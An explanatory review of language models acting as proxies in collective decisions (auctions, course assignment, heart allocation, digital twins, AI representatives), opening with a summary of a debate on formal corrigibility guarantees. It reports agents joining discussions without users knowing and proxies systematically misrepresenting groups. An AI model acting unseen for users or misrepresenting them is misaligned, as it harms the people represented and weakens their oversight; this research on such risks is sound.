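A reader who commented on Nayebi's post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* welcomed the work but asked how to make the number of states small in practice, which the theorems leave open. The reader also objected that a system with strict priorities may never get past the first, because almost any action slightly changes the chance that people will be able to correct the system later, and even a tiny change in that chance outweighs all the lower priorities. Nayebi replied that the first four objectives are checks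 on the system's next step, such as whether it waits for approval, and require no long-range predictions. The reader accepted this for the formal model but thought the hard part would be building an actual AI system that looks only one step ahead on those four objectives.

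## Language models that answer on people's behalf, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested language models as proxies, which answer an organiser's questions on a person's behalf with little or no input from her. The models have already learned a great deal about what people in general want, and some also have a particular person's past votes or interview answers. If the proxies' answers are good, people might need to communicate far less than the bounds require.

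### How much a good guess saves

Suppose a centre wants to know a person's favourite among 16 alternatives. If it knows nothing about her, she has to send 4 bits. Now suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of being her favourite and divides the other 10% equally among the remaining 15 alternatives. The centre can ask whether A is her favourite. She answers "yes" or "no" with 1 bit and, if the answer is "no", uses 4 more bits to name her favourite. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 bits, but the worst case rises from 4 bits to 5.

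The lowest possible average is the entropy of the model's prediction, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the answers, where p is each answer's probability. Here it is about 0.86 bits. The centre can get close to this if it asks many such questions and encodes the answers together. The most efficient code spends about 0.15 bits on the expected answer and 7.2 bits on each of the others, so someone with unusual tastes has to send more than she would without the model.

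An average can also hide differences between groups. Suppose the model guesses correctly for 95% of a majority that makes up nine tenths of the population, but for only 45% of everyone else. Overall, it is right 90% of the time. With the method above, members of the majority send 1.2 bits on average and members of the minority send 3.2. If the centre trusts the guesses without asking, nobody has to send anything, but the guesses are wrong for 5% of the majority and 55% of the minority.

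The worst-case bounds hold for every protocol, including one that consults a language model. If the model also has a person's private messages, those count as communication she sent earlier for another purpose. Average communication doesn't always fall much either. Nisan and Segal's hardest auctions take exponential communication on average, even though the auctioneer knows exactly how likely each valuation is. A proxy can therefore help only to the extent that people's real preferences are easier to predict than the worst case, and it takes experiments to find out whether they are.

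### Proxies for bidders and students

Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, ran combinatorial auctions in which each bidder had a proxy. Each proxy keeps a list of bundles and their values, which the auctioneer uses to propose an allocation and prices. If a bidder is unhappy with the proposal, her proxy must learn something new and add it to the list.

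A classical proxy, based on a method that Lahaie and Parkes published in 2004, asks a bidder which bundle she would rather have and what it is worth to her. It then removes items one at a time to find out which ones matter. If she chooses a bundle of a tablet, a stylus and headphones, but it is worth just as much to her without the headphones, the proxy adds only the tablet and stylus to its list. The language-model proxy instead uses the conversation so far to estimate the values of all the bundles she hasn't mentioned. One version starts by asking her an open question about what she wants.

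OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated all 27 bidders from written descriptions of their tastes, in nine auctions with three bidders and six items each. The classical proxy needed about ten interactions with its bidder to reach 75% of the greatest possible welfare. The language-model proxy needed four, or two if it started with the open-ended question.

The saving in bits may be smaller or even negative. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so a 100-word reply to an open question can contain about 500 bits. A price takes about ten, though a person may still find the reply easier to give. A more serious problem is that the same model simulated both the bidders and their proxies, so the proxies may have guessed better than they would with real people. The method also estimates a value for every bundle, which is practical for six items but not for 30.

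Full efficiency was harder to reach with guesses alone, so Huang and colleagues built a hybrid proxy that starts with the language model's guesses and later switches to the classical questions. It improved quickly and eventually found the best allocation, but it needed about ten more interactions than the classical proxy to learn a bidder's values exactly. The guess about A involved a similar tradeoff, since it reduced the average number of bits but raised the maximum.

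*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied course assignment at business schools. Some schools ask students to fill in a form giving a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses that go well or badly together, but students often make mistakes. In the experiment, each student also wrote one message in her own words, saying, for example, that she wanted her classes close together so that she could have a day off. A language model used the message to answer about 300 pairwise comparisons between possible timetables on her behalf, and a program used the answers to correct its estimate of her preferences.

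These students were simulated too. The message raised the value of the average student's timetable by 19.3% over using the form alone, compared with 14.2% when the simulated students answered 20 comparisons themselves. The proxies answered only 72–75% of the comparisons correctly, but the program allows for errors. To test how much error it could tolerate, Soumalias and colleagues replaced the proxies' answers with random ones of a known accuracy.

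| Comparisons answered correctly | Change in the timetable's value |
|---|---|
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

In theory, the program should be able to learn the true preferences from enough data if accuracy is above 50%, but 55% accuracy made timetables worse. The real proxies gained less than random answers with 70% accuracy. This may be because the random answers had independent errors, whereas a proxy that misreads a message repeats the same mistake in many comparisons.

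The gain depends on how inaccurate the forms are. When the simulated students' mistakes were halved, the gain fell to 3.9%, which was not statistically significant. The experiment also gave every course unlimited places, so it tested how well the program learned what students want, not how well it divided scarce places among them.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked real people to compare the results of two whole systems for allocating hearts. The comparison used six measures, such as the years of life gained per heart and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. People say what the system should achieve, and a computer works out which patients should get the hearts. Earlier studies of organ allocation usually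 asked which of two patients, or which characteristics of patients, should have priority.

The paper first shows why assumptions about preferences are needed. An outcome is a list of scores on d measures, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose the only assumption is that a higher score never makes an outcome worse. With d = 6, 20 outcomes have the same positive score on three measures and zero on the other three. Two people each privately mark some of these 20. Each person is satisfied only with outcomes that score at least as high on every measure as some outcome she marked.

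Because the squares add up to 1, an outcome that improves on a marked one in one respect must be worse in another. Each person is therefore satisfied only with the outcomes she has marked, and finding one that satisfies both people is as hard as set disjointness with 20 dates. With d measures (for even d), the number of dates is C(d, d/2), which also appears in the bound for auctions. The communication needed to find the best outcome thus grows exponentially with d, even if the protocol may use randomness and be wrong a third of the time.

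The argument also works with more than 20 outcomes. None of the scaled outcomes is better than another on every measure, so people could mark any number of them, even with only two measures. Keeping the list of measures short does not remove the difficulty, which comes from assuming almost nothing about people's preferences.

Zilberstein and colleagues therefore assume that preferences are linear, with one weight for each measure. The six weights add up to 1, so any five determine the sixth. Placing each of those five in one of 20 bands takes at most 22 bits.

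The method asks a person to compare two outcomes at a time, with "too close to call" as a third possible answer. In the first phase, the program keeps track of all the weights that fit her answers so far and picks a comparison that cuts through the middle of them. If there were only two measures, each answer would roughly halve the range of possible weights. The second phase starts with millions of possible outcomes. She ranks a small random sample of them by answering more comparisons, and the program discards every outcome that cannot be her favourite given her answers. Her favourite outcome has scores in the same proportions as her weights, so finding it reveals the weights. The first phase is fast in practice, and the second guarantees that the method finishes.

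Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the study, answering an average of 39.8 questions each, ranging from 17 to 74. The results exclude people who gave up, who had answered about eight questions on average. Each participant then answered ten more questions as a test. The weights predicted 80% of these choices correctly, excluding answers of "too close to call". Most errors involved outcomes that the weights rated almost equally.

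People could also explain their choices in writing, and 13 did. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations and the earlier answers to three language models and asked the models to predict the same people's test answers.

| Prediction method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Linear weights | 82.3% |
| Best language model with answers and explanations | 73.1% |
| Best language model with the linear weights as well | 79.2% |

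No language model did better than the linear weights. But with 13 people answering ten questions each, the difference between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers. The result is good evidence that a simple model with well-chosen questions can perform about as well as a language model, though not that it is better.

On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and much less to the other four measures. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximise the score based on these average weights. They then tested it in a simulation based on US transplant records from April to December 2019.

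| Policy | Years of life gained per heart | Transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities | Miles per heart | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rules | 4.5 | 58.8% | 610 | 0.66 |
| Always choose the patient who gains the most years | 10.2 | 60.8% | 745 | 0.92 |
| Trained on the average weights | 10.1 | 66.2% | 731 | 0.95 |
| Best possible with knowledge of the future | 10.1 | 67.3% | 322 | 1.00 |

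The second policy reaches 0.92 without using anyone's answers, so most of the increase from 0.66 to 0.95 came from a goal that a designer could have guessed. Asking each person forty questions added the last 0.03, mainly through fairer access. That gain may still matter a great deal to patients from disadvantaged communities.

### Twins that know the average but not the person

A digital twin is a language model that uses detailed information about a real person to predict how they would answer new questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides data for building twins from more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, report that these twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly. People's own answers change when they are asked the same questions again, and the twins were about 88% as accurate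 as people repeating themselves. Another group built twins of 1,052 people from interviews, and these were 86% as accurate by the same standard.

These figures don't show how much human input a twin can replace. Wang and colleagues point out that randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the people would leave the average unchanged, even though the answers would then contain no information about the individuals they were matched to. When they used the twins to repeat 12 behavioural studies, they could reproduce average results but learned little about who would differ from the average. Newer models and more detailed profiles helped in some respects but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

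The difference affects how many real people an organiser must ask. Suppose she wants to know the average answer to a question and can run as many twins as she likes. She asks some people the same question and uses their answers to correct the twins' errors. If the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is ρ, she needs 1 − ρ² times as many people as she would without twins. If she would otherwise need 1,000 people, she needs 360 when ρ = 0.8 and 910 when ρ = 0.3.

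Simulating more people soon stops helping if there are no real people to correct the errors. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) measures a model by the size of the human sample it can replace, and warns that many simulated answers can look precise while being systematically wrong. For example, a random sample of 100 people typically misjudges an evenly split vote by about five percentage points. A model that is typically off by five points is therefore worth about 100 people, even if it simulates a million. A second such model can add another 100 if its errors are independent of the first model's. But *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) shows that shared errors limit what a combination of models can be worth.

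*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tested whether language models could predict people's policy preferences in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers compared pairs of policies, chosen from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Models trained on some of the answers predicted the others better than a rule that assumed people always support the policies of their own side's candidate. Adding the predictions to a random sample also gave a more accurate estimate of what the whole group wanted than the sample alone.

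### Errors that don't cancel out

A proxy that is right 85% of the time can still misrepresent a group badly. Suppose it predicts the votes of 100 men and gets 15 wrong. If it mistakes eight Democrats for Republicans and seven Republicans for Democrats, each party's total among the men is off by one vote. If it mistakes 13 Democrats for Republicans and two Republicans for Democrats, each total is off by 11.

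Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found errors of the second kind. They gave two language models the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political interest of real voters, among other details, and compared the models' predictions with the votes those people reported in three US presidential elections. For 2020, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 85% of individual votes correctly, and its predicted Democratic share was only 3.1 points off overall. But the predicted share was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, so the predicted gender gap was more than three times the real one. Among Native Americans, the predicted share was about 14 points too high, although that group had only 89 people.

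Asking Claude again did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. An instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community raised the error for Native Americans from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the largest error for men and women by 42% without a significant loss of accuracy. With a correct prior, true information about a person could not make predictions worse on average, so the model must have given gender too much weight. But leaving out race moved Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too low. To know which details to leave out, an organiser would have to compare the predictions with real votes, which the proxy was meant to replace.

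### Representatives that deliberate

Some proxies take part in discussions as well as answering questions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and can then join discussions without her. Users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join.

Opinions that agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. This suggests that when a user has said nothing about a topic, the agent's opinion comes largely from the model's own prior, although Low and colleagues had only 33 interview-based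 opinions.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people in the United States what they thought of being represented in this way. Each person helped to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety, using three different procedures:

- talking directly with four AI agents that represented fictional people;
- giving an interview to an agent, which then took part in the discussion for her;
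- giving an interview to a single AI system, which wrote the budget by itself.

Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the representative and 6.1 for the single system. People considered the first two about equally fair. They changed their own views slightly more when they took part themselves, by 15.4 percentage points of the budget compared with 13.9. A representative can save its user time, but the user may learn less from the other side's arguments. The study did not include a discussion among real people, and participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer one to a representative.

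Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that simulated people gave their agents in almost 6,000 further discussions. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if she told her agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state her preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were based on Claude also had more influence. Two people with equally strong preferences can therefore have unequal influence because one writes better instructions or uses a different model. Four fifths of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system.

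### What people keep from their proxies

People also choose how much to tell a proxy. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this choice with game theory. In their model, a proxy's estimate of what its user wants is on average

λ × (her true preference) + (1 − λ) × (the model's prior),

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. Revealing more also takes more effort, and nobody finds it worthwhile to reveal everything. The group's decision is the average of the proxies' estimates.

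Suppose Alice and Bob share an office, and the model's prior for the temperature is 20 degrees. Alice wants 24. If Bob also wants 24 and reveals enough for λ = 1/2, his proxy submits 22. If Alice reveals nothing, her proxy submits 20, so the office is set to 21, 3 degrees below what she wants. If Bob wants 16 instead, his proxy submits 18 and the office is set to 19, 5 degrees too cold for her. In the model, discomfort grows with the square of the difference, so Alice has more reason to reveal her preference in the second case. In general, people reveal more when they disagree than when they agree and can leave the effort to one another.

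People whose preferences are close to the prior also have an advantage. If Alice wants 20 and Bob wants 16, direct participation gives 18. With proxies, Alice says nothing, Bob reveals enough for λ = 1/2, and the office is set to 19. Alice gets closer to what she wants without any effort because the prior for everyone, including Bob, is 20. Chen and colleagues show that the members' total dissatisfaction with the decision is never lower with proxies than with direct participation, although proxies can be better overall if participating requires enough effort.

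The model leaves out lying, though people could benefit from it here. If Alice wants 24, she could move the average closer to 24 by telling her proxy that she wants 30. Huang and colleagues likewise assume that bidders are honest with their proxies. A truthful mechanism could remove the reason to lie, but it is hard even to say what counts as a lie in free text.

Proxies can at least let people check what is said on their behalf. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used 45-minute interviews to predict how strongly each participant supported a policy, then showed her the prediction and let her correct it. Checking a prediction takes far less communication than an interview, but someone with many proxies or many decisions can't check them all. HABERMOLT sends each user a weekly email about the action by her agent that another language model rates most likely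 to misrepresent her. That model compares the action with the agent's notes, so it can easily miss a view she has never mentioned.
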